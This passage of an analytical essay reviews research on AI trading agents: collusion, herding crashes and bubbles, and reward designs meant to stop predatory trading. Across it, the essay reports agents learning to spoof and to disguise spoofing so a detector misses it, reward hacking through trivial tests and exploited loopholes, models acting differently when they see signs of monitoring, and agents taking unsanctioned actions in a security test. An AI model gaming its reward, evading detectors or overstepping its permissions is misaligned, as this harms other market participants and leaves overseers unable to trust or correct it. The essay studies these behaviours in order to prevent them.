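The learners use Q-learning, with a table of estimates for each action in each situation. A situation here consists of the last period's price and asset value and the current asset value, and the actions are 15 order sizes. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry:

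Q(s, x) ← (1 − α)Q(s, x) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, x′)].

Here, s is the situation, x is the order, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the next situation. The weight on later profits, γ, is 0.95. The parameter α, which sets how quickly new results replace old ones, is 0.01. The algorithm tries orders at random at first and does so less often as training goes on.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session counted as settled only when no trader's strategy had changed for a million periods. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period were one second of stock market trading, even the shortest session would last more than three years.

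*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that trading algorithms earned more than traders competing with each other would have in a wide range of markets, even though the algorithms could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate. This happened when there was little noise trading or a lot of it, but not in between.

### Punishment and learned caution

When there is little noise, each trader can infer from the price what the other did. If A buys 450 shares instead of 300, the price rises by $7.50 instead of $6, and B can respond to the difference. The algorithms learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They traded aggressively after a suspicious price move, which lowered everyone's profit and made it a poor choice to stop colluding.

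Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can sustain such a strategy only if noise is low and information-insensitive investors are numerous. Without those investors, the market maker sets the price mainly by inferring the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and they cannot learn enough from the price to monitor each other.

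When there is a lot of noise, the algorithms trade less aggressively for a different reason. A large order sometimes loses heavily because random orders happen to move the price against it. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops placing it, so no later results correct the estimate. When a large order does well by luck, the algorithm keeps placing it until further results correct the estimate. Large orders therefore tend to drop out, and both traders end up buying less than competing traders would. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

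Less noise strengthens the punishment mechanism but weakens the over-pruning mechanism. Greater patience (a higher γ) strengthens only punishment. In the theory, a larger number of informed traders weakens both. Both mechanisms make the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

All the learners in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this similarity helps the learners collude but is not essential. They also let the algorithms choose their own α, and found that the learners could all settle on a cruder way of learning, even though one of them could have gained by switching to a better method.

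These results apply only partly to predatory trading. Selling short ahead of a forced sale is risky because the sale may never come, so an algorithm prone to over-pruning would probably abandon the strategy. The same caution that raises profits in this market would then protect a distressed fund. Punishment could sustain joint predation, but only if prices are calm enough for traders to monitor each other, which is unlikely in a crisis.

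### Whether to call it collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counted 322 uses of the word "collusion" and its variants in the study. He objected that collusion means secret agreement, while the study's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they jointly earn more than they would by competing, and if each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. The cartel row in the table meets both conditions. The definition is reasonable as a matter of vocabulary, since economists have long used "tacit collusion" for arrangements that nobody agreed to.

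But the definition doesn't separate the two mechanisms. Two traders who are merely too cautious also meet both conditions, although neither would retaliate if the other deviated. Brown's complaint applies more strongly to that case. The distinction matters in practice because a better learning method can correct excess caution but would not by itself end an arrangement that punishment keeps profitable.

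### A test for punishment

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for punishment. They copied a running simulated market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so any differences came from the forced move. They counted agents as enforcing a cartel if the rival responded more aggressively than a trader maximizing only current profit would, and if deviating lost money.

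The test used Kyle's trading market and a pricing game in which two firms sell similar products and each can win customers by undercutting the other.

| Agents | Market | Profit (0 = competition, 1 = cartel) | Does the rival punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | Pricing | 0.86 | Yes |
| Q-learners | Trading | 0.46 | No |
| Small language model trained against itself | Trading | 1.23 | No |
| The same model trained against a rival that copies its last price | Pricing | 0.96 | No |
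| The same model trained against a rival that undercuts it | Pricing | 0.96 | In 4 of 9 training runs |
| GPT-5.5, prompted but not trained further | Trading | −0.78 | No |

The Q-learners in the trading market cut their orders 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Yet when one learner deviated, its rival never reacted, and the deviation earned extra profit equal to 23% of a competitive period's profit. A learner that valued only the current period, and so had no punishment to avoid, traded even less. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu updated each learner's estimates for the orders it had not placed as well as those it had.

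This is good evidence for over-pruning. It is less informative about price triggers, because Tran and Yu's market has no information-insensitive investors, and Dou and colleagues' theory predicts no punishment without them. When Tran and Yu lowered the noise, rivals did respond to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

**Trained language models.** In the trading market, the small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. This habit happened to earn slightly more than a cartel would in a deep market, and it led to almost exactly competitive trading in a thinner one. The model placed the same orders when it had no rival, so a regulator who looked only at its profits in the deep market would have wrongly concluded that it was colluding.

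The model's strategy in the pricing game depended on the rival it trained against. It learned to keep prices high but never to punish a cut when its rival copied its last price, and it learned to match cuts when its rival often undercut it. When two copies of the same version played each other, they earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, and prices were almost the same for both versions. Undercutting was unprofitable only against the second version, and mainly for large cuts.

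No language model learned on its own to start the costly price war that would have stopped the rival from undercutting, even though the war would have been profitable overall. In each of nine training runs, the model started one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained on the results, the model learned the strategy in every run. Whether an agent learns such a strategy may depend on whether its training leads it to try it, as with pushing a price past a fund's margin threshold.

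**Prompted language models.** Tran and Yu also tested 13 language models that received instructions but no further training. None of the traders punished a deviation unless told to, and they earned competitive profits or less. When some traders could exchange one message per period, 79% to 84% of messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat and no trader responded to a deviation. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 matched price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

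Other experiments found more collusion, mostly among sellers setting prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) gave pricing agents a goal such as maximizing long-run profit, up to 100 periods of market history, and notes on their own earlier plans. The agents kept prices above the competitive level, and each firm's price tended to follow its rival's earlier price, which the paper treated as evidence of punishment. This evidence is weak, because Tran and Yu reproduced the pattern with an agent whose only goal was current profit and which therefore had no reason to punish.

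In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers traded for 30 rounds. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other or when someone pressed them for profit, and they colluded less under regulatory oversight. Groups that mixed different language models did not always collude less.

Mixing different kinds of algorithms may be a better way to prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two copies of a DeepSeek model settled into sustained high prices after 195 rounds on average. When a Q-learner replaced one copy, sustained collusion did not emerge.

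### When caution causes a run

Learned caution can do more damage where the cautious choice is to leave first. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, replaced the investors in a model of a mutual fund with Q-learners or with copies of the language model DeepSeek R1. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can choose to redeem early for 1 or stay. Those who stay receive

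2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the economy and W is the number who redeem. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling the fund's assets in a hurry.

At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if nobody redeems but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do, so either a full run or no run is possible. Everyone should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77.

In the middle range, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at almost the same value of θ. Copies of the language model made different predictions about one another, and only some redeemed. When Anand and colleagues gave each copy a slightly different private signal of θ, the copies coordinated better, close to the theoretical threshold.

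The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund would pay out at all, which left the average return unchanged. The language model's decisions barely changed, but the Q-learners began to redeem even when the economy was strong enough to make staying the better choice. A few defaults had lowered their estimated value of staying, and they then stayed too rarely to correct it. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after the idea that someone who has been burned avoids the stove even when it is cold.

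Over-pruning works in much the same way, but here it makes a run more likely and leaves the learners worse off. They had no incentive to destabilize the fund, because anyone who redeems receives 1 whatever happens to the others. Their training also counted only the immediate reward, so they could not have learned to start a run for a later gain.

### Four hundred agents that sell on a fall

Agents can also deepen a crash by making the same mistake at the same time. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well with naive traders as long as their errors are independent, but that agents built on the same model or data may make the same errors.

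Wang and Saxena measured how large a crash such shared behaviour could produce. They first showed three language models a stock's recent prices and a position of 300 shares, and recorded whether each would buy, sell or hold. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

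Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for a stock worth $100, in which simple value traders bought below that price and sold above it. Hundreds of agents, each holding 300 shares, chose an action every four minutes with the probabilities measured for one of the models. An agent that sold did so in one order for its whole position. As the market became more volatile, each share traded moved the price more, up to five times as much.

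Two shocks came from outside the agents. A program selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6% on its own. Another, selling 220,000 shares over five minutes, produced a 9.2% fall similar to the flash crash of 2010. The table gives the deepest fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs.

| | Smaller sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
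| 400 Gemini agents | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, exchange pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, loss limit | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, automatic freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The 400 DeepSeek agents held barely half as many shares as the program behind the larger crash, yet they almost doubled the fall. They did much of their selling when the price was already low and the market was least able to absorb it. The larger crash reached 13.8% with 200 agents and 23.7% with 800.

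It also took several hundred agents to turn the smaller sale into a price fall of at least 5%. This happened in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94% with 300, and in 58% of runs with 600 Gemini agents and 92% with 800. These agent counts apply to a thinly traded stock. When value traders bought twice as much, the outside crash was 4.6% without agents and 8.6% with 400.

Mixing the three models reduced the 17.3% fall to 12.8%, and letting agents decide at different intervals reduced it to 13.3%. Faster decisions made the fall worse, and it reached 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute.

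The automatic freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of its position's value. Both worked without calling the language model, and either one reduced the larger crash to the size it would have had without agents. But the freeze also stopped 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times in an hour with no shock. Wang and Saxena's version of the pause that US exchanges use for large stocks helped less, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average also falls when the selling is spread over several minutes.

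A stop-loss, which sells a position instead of freezing it, can protect one investor but force a whole population of agents to sell. When agents sold automatically after a 3% loss, each wave of sales pushed others past the same limit, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs across all the shocks tested. The freeze didn't prevent this in the larger crash, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

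The experiment is strong evidence that shared behaviour can amplify a crash in a thin market, but it doesn't show that agents have an incentive to amplify one. In the larger crash, the DeepSeek agents' owners ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had held their shares. The agents also followed fixed probabilities, so they couldn't learn from the crash.

### Agents rewarded for different things

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) compared agents trained with three different rewards on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The "arbitrageur" was rewarded for risk-adjusted return, with penalties for volatility and frequent trading. The "manipulator" received a bonus for trading often, and the "herd-follower" a bonus for holding more after prices had risen. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy losses, while manipulators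 had the fewest but longest.

These differences concern the agents' own returns, not the quality of the market. Each agent trained alone on past prices that its orders could not change, so even the manipulator could not affect the market. The findings also rest on one training run per configuration and a visual comparison of charts. They support only the claim that the reward shapes the strategy, and do not show which rewards would make a market more or less stable.

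### Learning to create a bubble together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), a follow-up by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, provides the closest evidence that several agents can learn to destabilize a market for profit. It describes a market with a few informed speculators, many trend followers, and other traders who might correct the price but have limited capital. The speculators can create a bubble together, using the kind of pump and dump that Mizuta's single agent learned. In a "negative bubble" they do the reverse, selling first and buying back below the asset's value.

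Cooperation is harder here than in the earlier market. Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to get out before the others. If one refuses to take part, no large bubble forms, so the others have little profit to take away as punishment. Still, when trend following was strong, the algorithms learned to create and exploit bubbles without communicating, using a more complicated form of price trigger. These algorithms had a planning component that predicted how current trades would change the market later. According to Goldstein, ordinary Q-learners did not behave this way.

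The agents in this experiment profit by making prices less stable, unlike Wang and Saxena's agents. But the traders who lose to them are trend followers who choose to trade, not leveraged funds that have to sell, so a negative bubble is not yet a crisis. Goldstein argues that results from such experiments are credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, aren't aware of whether they are in a laboratory. The simulated market may still not resemble a real one, and agents can behave differently in different markets. Tran and Yu's Q-learners, for example, punished deviations in one simulated market and ignored them in another.

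Currency crises may be a second example. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, studies speculators who profit from attacking a currency if enough of them attack to break its fixed exchange rate. The abstract reports that Q-learners may coordinate on the attack better than human traders, particularly when the currency's underlying value is uncertain. Conference slides on the same paper, Yang (2025), report the opposite, that Q-learners attack less often and so avoid crises. Anand and colleagues describe the paper as showing that Q-learning can trigger attacks. Even if it does show this, the learners were given attacking as an available action, so they did not have to discover how to cause a crisis.

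### An experiment with several learners and a forced seller

None of these studies shows agents jointly driving a leveraged fund into a forced sale because it is profitable. An experiment could combine their methods by putting two or more learners in a market with a leveraged fund like Brunnermeier and Pedersen's, where failed attempts to force a sale lose money. Because learners rarely try a costly first step, some training runs should make them sell enough to reach the fund's forced-sale threshold, and others should let them find it on their own.

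The lowest price would show how much the learners cooperated. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example with two predators, the price falls to 110 if they compete and to 100 if they collude, so a low of 104 would be 60% of the way to collusion. Researchers could then use Tran and Yu's test to find out why the learners cooperated. They would copy the market in the middle of the fall, force one learner to buy back early, and see whether the others punished it.

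Two further runs would distinguish preying on the fund from behaviour that looks similar. In one, the fund would hold the same shares without debt. If the learners still sold heavily, they would be manipulating the price or following a habit. The other run would remove the learners' orders to measure how much of the fall they had caused. Learners that deepened the fall but lost money, as Wang and Saxena's agents did, would be herding.

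Researchers could also replace the fund with 400 agents that sell at the rates measured for DeepSeek. Such agents are almost as predictable as a fund with a known margin threshold. A trader who shorted 10,000 shares and bought them back at the low would earn $81,000 more from a 17.3% fall than from a 9.2% one. Repeating the experiment with two, six and eighteen learners would show whether competition for that money protects the sellers or whether the learners find a way to share it.

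## Rewards that remove the incentive

If an agent is rewarded only for profit, money made by forcing a leveraged fund to sell counts as much as money made any other way. Developers can try to prevent the agent from forcing such sales by changing the reward, or by training the agent to refuse some ways of making money.

Two examples based on Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model are useful for testing each proposal. In the first, a victim must sell 8 shares whatever anyone else does, and the predator gains 32 by selling 8 shares alongside it and then buying them back. In the second, the predator sells 6 shares to push a healthy fund below its wealth limit. This forces the fund to sell, and the predator gains 48. Some rewards remove the gain from causing a forced sale but leave the gain from exploiting one that would happen anyway.

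### Penalizing the agent's own risk

Many trading rewards already include a deduction for risk. A common form is

reward = E[Π] − (η/2)Var(Π),

where Π is the agent's profit and η sets how much its variance counts. Nobody else's losses appear in the formula.

The deduction can still discourage a harmful trade by accident. In an earlier example, a push raised the probability of a crisis from 1% to 3%, and a crisis was worth an extra $10 million to the agent. The push had an expected gain of $50,000 after costs. With profit in millions of dollars, a crisis of probability p contributes 100p(1 − p) to the variance, so the push raises that contribution from 0.99 to 2.91. If η is 0.1, the deduction grows by $96,000, which is more than the push's expected gain.

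But suppose a shock has already made a crisis 60% likely, and the agent could push that to 80%. The variance would fall from 24 to 16, because the agent would be more certain of its windfall. The deduction would shrink by $400,000, which the agent would gain on top of any extra profit. A penalty that restrains the agent in calm markets can therefore encourage it to make a likely crisis even more likely.

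Penalizing large losses doesn't help in the example with 8 shares either, because the predator's account is down by 64 at its lowest point whether it sells alongside the victim or holds its shares and waits. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that the falling value of its shares could give the predator another reason to sell.

Brunnermeier points out that value-at-risk also does not distinguish between moderate and extreme losses in the tail, so an agent may find strategies that have a low value-at-risk while building up hidden exposure. For example, a position with a 4% chance of losing $1 million and one with a 4% chance of losing $100 million both have a value-at-risk of zero at the 95% level. The measure constrains an agent that profits from crises even less, because that agent does not lose money in a crisis.

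Risk penalties are still worth having because an agent that borrows less is less likely to become a forced seller that others can exploit. But these penalties don't account for the damage an agent does to others.

### Charging for harm

A developer could instead subtract a charge from the agent's reward. In the example where the victim must sell anyway, the predator gains 8k − k²/2 from selling k shares and buying them back. With a flat charge of c on each share sold, it keeps

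(8 − c)k − k²/2,

which is largest at k = 8 − c.

| Charge per share | Shares the predator sells | Victim's loss | Predator's gain after the charge | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 104 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 108 |

A charge of 4 per share halves the predator's sales but reduces the victim's loss by only a quarter, because the first shares it sells do the most harm. A charge of 8 stops the predation. The charge needed equals the size of the victim's position multiplied by the price impact of one share, so a victim with 80 shares to sell would require a charge of 80. If the charge applied to everyone, the victim would also pay 8 on each of its own 8 shares, for a total of 64, twice its loss to the predator.

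A flat charge per share works differently when the predator has to cause the sale. The fund fails only if the predator sells at least 6 shares, so a charge of 4 per share doesn't lead it to sell slightly less. It still sells 6 and keeps 24 of its original gain of 48. The charge has to be at least 8 per share to remove the whole gain.

The alternative is to subtract the victim's loss from the predator's reward. In the example with 8 shares, the victim's loss equals the predator's gain, so subtracting the full loss leaves the predator with nothing however much it sells, and any small trading cost would make it better off leaving the victim alone. But the penalty has to cover the whole loss. If it covers 80%, the predator keeps a fifth of 8k − k²/2, which is still largest at k = 8, so it sells as much as it would with no penalty. An estimate of harm that is slightly too low could therefore be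 useless, and a developer would do better to overestimate the harm.

**Measuring the loss.** Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish a position's "orderly liquidation value", what the trader could raise by selling secretly, from its "distressed liquidation value", what the trader raises when others prey on them. In the example these are 896 and 864, so the harm is 32. In a real market, only the 864 is visible. A developer with a simulator can rerun the day without the agent's orders and see what the victim would have received, so charging the agent for the harm is much more practical in training than in live trading.

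Even with a perfect simulator, a developer would still have to decide how to divide the blame. Suppose two agents sell 3 shares each and together cause the fund to fail, losing 272. The fund would have survived without either agent's orders, so each agent appears responsible for the whole 272. If they sell 6 shares each, the fund still fails when either agent's orders are removed, so neither appears responsible. A developer could avoid this problem by removing all the agents' orders at once and dividing the difference among them, but that requires training the agents together, which rival firms don't do.

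It is also unclear which losses should count. A trader who correctly expects bad earnings and sells before the announcement leaves the buyer worse off, but charging the trader for that loss would discourage the trading that keeps prices accurate. In the example with 8 shares, the predator's gain is a transfer from the victim, so a tax on the net loss to society would be zero. The stronger case for a charge is that the victim's loss may cause other firms to fail.

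Economists have proposed charging banks for the damage they do to the wider financial system. *Measuring Systemic Risk*, by Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, suggests taxing each bank partly on how short of capital it would be when the whole financial system was short of capital. Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR is the value-at-risk of the financial system given the condition of one institution. A bank's contribution to systemic risk is the amount by which the system's value-at-risk worsens when the bank goes from its normal state into distress.

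These measures suit a bank whose own failure would hurt others. They could badly misjudge a predatory agent, which makes money when the system is in trouble and so might look like one of the safest firms in the market by the capital measure. CoVaR also measures how losses move together without identifying their cause, so two banks that hold the same bonds may appear to endanger the system even if neither affects the other. A tax on predatory agents would need to measure how their orders affect other firms, which again requires estimating how the trading day would have gone without them.

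### Removing one route to profit

Another approach leaves the profit in the reward but stops the agent from gaining by one particular route. This requires a map of how its actions lead to reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's decision, through the things it affects, to its reward. For a trading agent, part of the diagram might be:

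- order → price → profit
- order → price → fund's margin call → forced sale → later price → profit

An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over something, call it X, if influencing X is a means to more reward. To test for this, Everitt and colleagues imagine that X responds to a different decision d while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some choice of d would change the expected reward:

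E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here U is the reward, o is what the agent observes, and U_{X_d} is the reward when X alone takes the value it would have had under d. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. The fund's margin call lies on such a path.

The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether it is harmful. For example, an agent that splits a large order into pieces to get a better price also has an incentive to control the price, but other traders benefit from its restraint. The incentive also doesn't establish that the agent intends to control the price. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit or suffer from control over a variable.

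Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this analysis into a training method. The developer first picks out what they call the "delicate" part of the world, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. One of their examples is the market price of an asset, since deliberately influencing it may be illegal. The agent then chooses the action a that maximizes

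U(a, Z_ā),

where Z is the delicate part, ā is a default action such as doing nothing, and Z_ā is how Z would have developed under that default. The agent gets no credit for changing Z.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 but a person is standing in the way, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, so that the agent has no incentive to change it, the agent takes the long path, but it still takes the short one if the person falls in by accident. A regulator might want a similar trading agent, one that can profit from a crisis but gains nothing by causing it.

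### What happens when every trade moves the price

Suppose the developer treats the price as the delicate part and doing nothing as the default. When the predator tries to bring down a healthy fund, the default price stays at 116 and the fund survives. Selling 6 shares and buying them back at the same price earns nothing, so the gain of 48 disappears.

The gain from exploiting a sale that is already under way does not. By default, the victim's selling takes the price from 116 to 108. An agent that sells k shares alongside it at those prices, then buys them back at 108, scores

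k(116 − k/2) − 108k = 8k − k²/2.

This is exactly the profit it would have made in the real market, because a predator gains from the victim's price impact, not its own. A path-specific objective for the price therefore removes the incentive to cause a forced sale but does not protect a fund that already has to sell.

It also gives the agent no reason to limit its price impact. An agent scored at prices its orders do not affect would learn to trade as though the market were infinitely deep. A better choice might be to treat only the fund's forced sale as delicate, so that the agent still pays for its own price impact. In the example with 6 shares, the agent's selling would lower the price to 110, its buying would return the price to 116, and the agent would break even before other costs. To do this, the developer has to know which funds might fail and at what prices.

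Farquhar, Carey and Everitt stress that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to do harm. In a simulated news service, their method slowed the drift in readers' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but some drift continued even when the service picked articles at random. Markets with many leveraged funds are unlikely to be stable in this sense. An agent selling alongside the victim pushes the price down to 100 instead of 108, which could cause another fund to fail even though the agent gains nothing from that failure.

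The method also requires knowing what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments generally cannot reveal this when effects unfold over several steps, though a simulator can under further assumptions. Recorded prices are a crude substitute. In Mizuta's experiment, the agent stopped pumping and dumping when its orders did not affect prices, but an agent trained that way could still exploit any forced sale it learned to predict.

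### Shorter horizons

Preying on a fund often means accepting a cost now for a gain later, so a developer might train the agent to care only about the present. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with advice about the future. At each step, the agent maximizes

r_now + r_approval,

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing how the action turned out.

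The MONA paper tests its method on a language model that first writes tests for a piece of software and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on better, unseen tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better. The paper also proves that the agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards, although it still has one over the approval it receives for the current step.

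This approach is attractive for trading because the overseer does not need to recognize a harmful plan. If an agent spends $150,000 today to make a crisis more likely next week, and the overseer sees no use in the trade, the agent gets only the loss. But trading firms usually judge a strategy by its results, and when Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step exploits could return. A firm that approves whichever trades made money last month would therefore lose the protection.

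A short horizon can also create an incentive that a longer one would remove. In the earlier example of a thinly traded stock, an agent that shorts 1,000 shares sells at an average of $99.50 and leaves the price at $99. If the reward values the position at the latest price, the agent has a paper gain of $500. Buying the shares back would raise the price and erase the gain, but an agent with a short horizon ignores that later loss. It could therefore learn to push prices down even with no forced seller in the market. Valuing the position at what it would cost to close would remove this incentive, at least for price impact that the developer can measure.

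Much of a crisis can also happen within a single step. In the 2010 flash crash, one drop of 12.75 points took about half a second, so an agent rewarded once a minute could have collected its entire gain from that drop in one reward. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent exploits within a single step. They did not recommend it for early-2025 systems because they considered the risks from those systems limited. MONA's limit on planning may also reduce performance. For example, a trading agent would need approval to buy from a forced seller and wait a week for the price to recover.

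### Penalizing side effects

A developer might simply penalize the agent for changing the market. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt contrast their method with proposals by Turner and colleagues and by Krakovna and colleagues, which discourage changes to the environment whether or not the agent gains from them. A simple version for trading would be

reward = profit − β × |price − price if the agent had not traded|.

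If the penalty applies to the largest gap between the two prices, selling k shares alongside the victim adds a penalty of kβ. This is the same as a flat charge of β per share, so a β of 8 stops the predation.

A trader that supports the price by buying 2 of the victim's shares during the sale receives a penalty of 16. The formula penalizes calming and destabilizing trades alike, so a strong enough penalty would make the agent stop trading when other traders most need a buyer.

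Measuring the change from the price before the crisis would favour the buyer, but it would also reward an agent with enough money for resisting every price move, including one that bad news justifies. To penalize only moves away from fair value, the developer would have to know what fair value is. A workable compromise might be to penalize trades for specific harms in a simulator, such as reducing liquidity or setting off margin calls.

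### Training an agent not to spoof

If developers can't write a formula for misconduct, they may be able to train a program to recognize it. Byrd tried this in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), using a simulated stock market with about 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book. He programmed a trader to spoof, recorded its orders, and trained a neural network to distinguish them from other traders' orders. The network scored each sequence of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing), and classified examples from the same simulation almost perfectly.

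Byrd then trained a Q-learning agent on profit alone. It could buy, sell, place offers below the market price and cancel them, and it learned to spoof without being instructed to. To prevent this, he used the detector's score Θ in two ways. One method multiplied the reward for each profitable trade by 1 − Θ. The other, called reranking, lowered the probability of choosing any action that would make the agent's recent orders look like spoofing.

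| Agent | Average detector score | Average daily profit | Average result for order-book traders, excluding the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot place or cancel spoofing orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Rewarded for profit alone | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reward reduced by the detector | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Actions reranked by the detector | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both methods greatly reduced the detector's score while leaving the agent with about a third of its profit. Byrd concludes that the agents learned not to spoof. But they earned roughly fifty times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and the order-book traders lost nearly fifty times as much. Some of that profit may have come from honest use of the extra actions, but it may also have come from a form of spoofing that the detector missed. The experiment can't rule this out because Byrd counts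 behaviour as spoofing only if the detector gives it a high score. He acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognizes.

The agent has a reason to find such gaps, because evading the detector raises its reward. Byrd cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as market making. Reducing the reward may also not be enough to deter spoofing. At a score of 0.755, the agent keeps about a quarter of its profit, so spoofing would still be more profitable than the best honest strategy if it earned more than about four times as much before the reduction.

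Predatory trading would be harder to detect than spoofing. A detector given only an agent's last 20 orders cannot determine whether a leveraged fund is near its limit, and the same sale might be predatory or prudent depending on the day. Developers could generate training examples in a simulator with forced sellers, labelling a sale as harmful if a fund would have survived without it. The detector would then learn to predict the harm charge and would have the same attribution problems.

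### Rule books and incomplete objectives

An LLM agent can read a rule that nobody has turned into a formula. Hall suggests building on a method that Anthropic described in 2022, in which a model checks its own answers against a written "constitution" and learns to comply with it. A regulator or exchange could require agents like Flo to learn its rule book this way. Each firm would adapt the training to its own models, correct any gap between the agent's behaviour and the regulator's intention, and keep repeating the rules, since later training can make a network forget what it learned.

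A rule book would probably discourage spoofing, but much predatory trading is legal, so an agent that followed every rule could still sell ahead of a fund in distress. Hall wants a test of whether an agent values compliance itself, but this would also be difficult to carry out. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some models changed their behaviour when they saw signs of monitoring, so a model that passes a test before deployment may act differently afterwards.

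Recent evidence on agents under pressure is indirect and does not show how often a trading agent with good compliance training would break a rule for money. In the 2025 double-auction experiment, pressure for profit increased collusion, but the agents had not been trained on a rule book. According to Brunnermeier, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had switched off the providers' cyber safeguards, and no trading profit was at stake.

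Developers of LLM agents may have an easier way to find learned strategies that profit from instability. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) improved a model's reward by repeatedly rewriting its instructions instead of changing its weights. When the reward had a loophole, the new instructions described in plain language how to exploit it. Deleting those lines made the model better behaved and preserved its legitimate gains. If the same held for trading, a developer might find the instruction "sell before funds near their margin limits" and remove it. However, the experiments did not involve markets, and an LLM agent might work out the strategy again from its general knowledge.

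Brunnermeier suggests leaving an agent's objective incomplete. The agent would treat its reward, instructions and training examples as evidence about what people want, and would infer the preferences of regulators and central banks from their behaviour. Its uncertainty about what people want would give it a reason to accept human oversight.

For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its supervisor would value a sale at 48 and a 30% chance that the supervisor would value it at −100. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 × 48 − 0.3 × 100 = 3.6. If the agent asks first and the supervisor blocks a harmful sale, the expected value is 0.7 × 48 = 33.6. Asking is better as long as the sale has more than about an 11% chance of still being available after the delay. An agent certain of its objective would gain nothing by asking.

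This works only if the supervisor can recognize a harmful sale. Brunnermeier warns that a person who approves an action they cannot understand is approving it blindly. The agent may also infer the wrong preferences from what officials do. If a central bank has repeatedly rescued markets, the agent might conclude that the bank wants prices supported at any cost. An agent that learned to predict the bank's preferences could also use that knowledge to provoke a rescue.

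### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Removes the gain from exploiting a forced sale? | Removes the gain from causing one? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the agent's own risk | No | No | Leaves out other people's losses |
| Flat charge per share | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough | Also falls on harmless trades |
| Charge for the victim's loss | Yes, if it covers the full loss | Yes, if correctly attributed | Requires knowing what would have happened without the agent |
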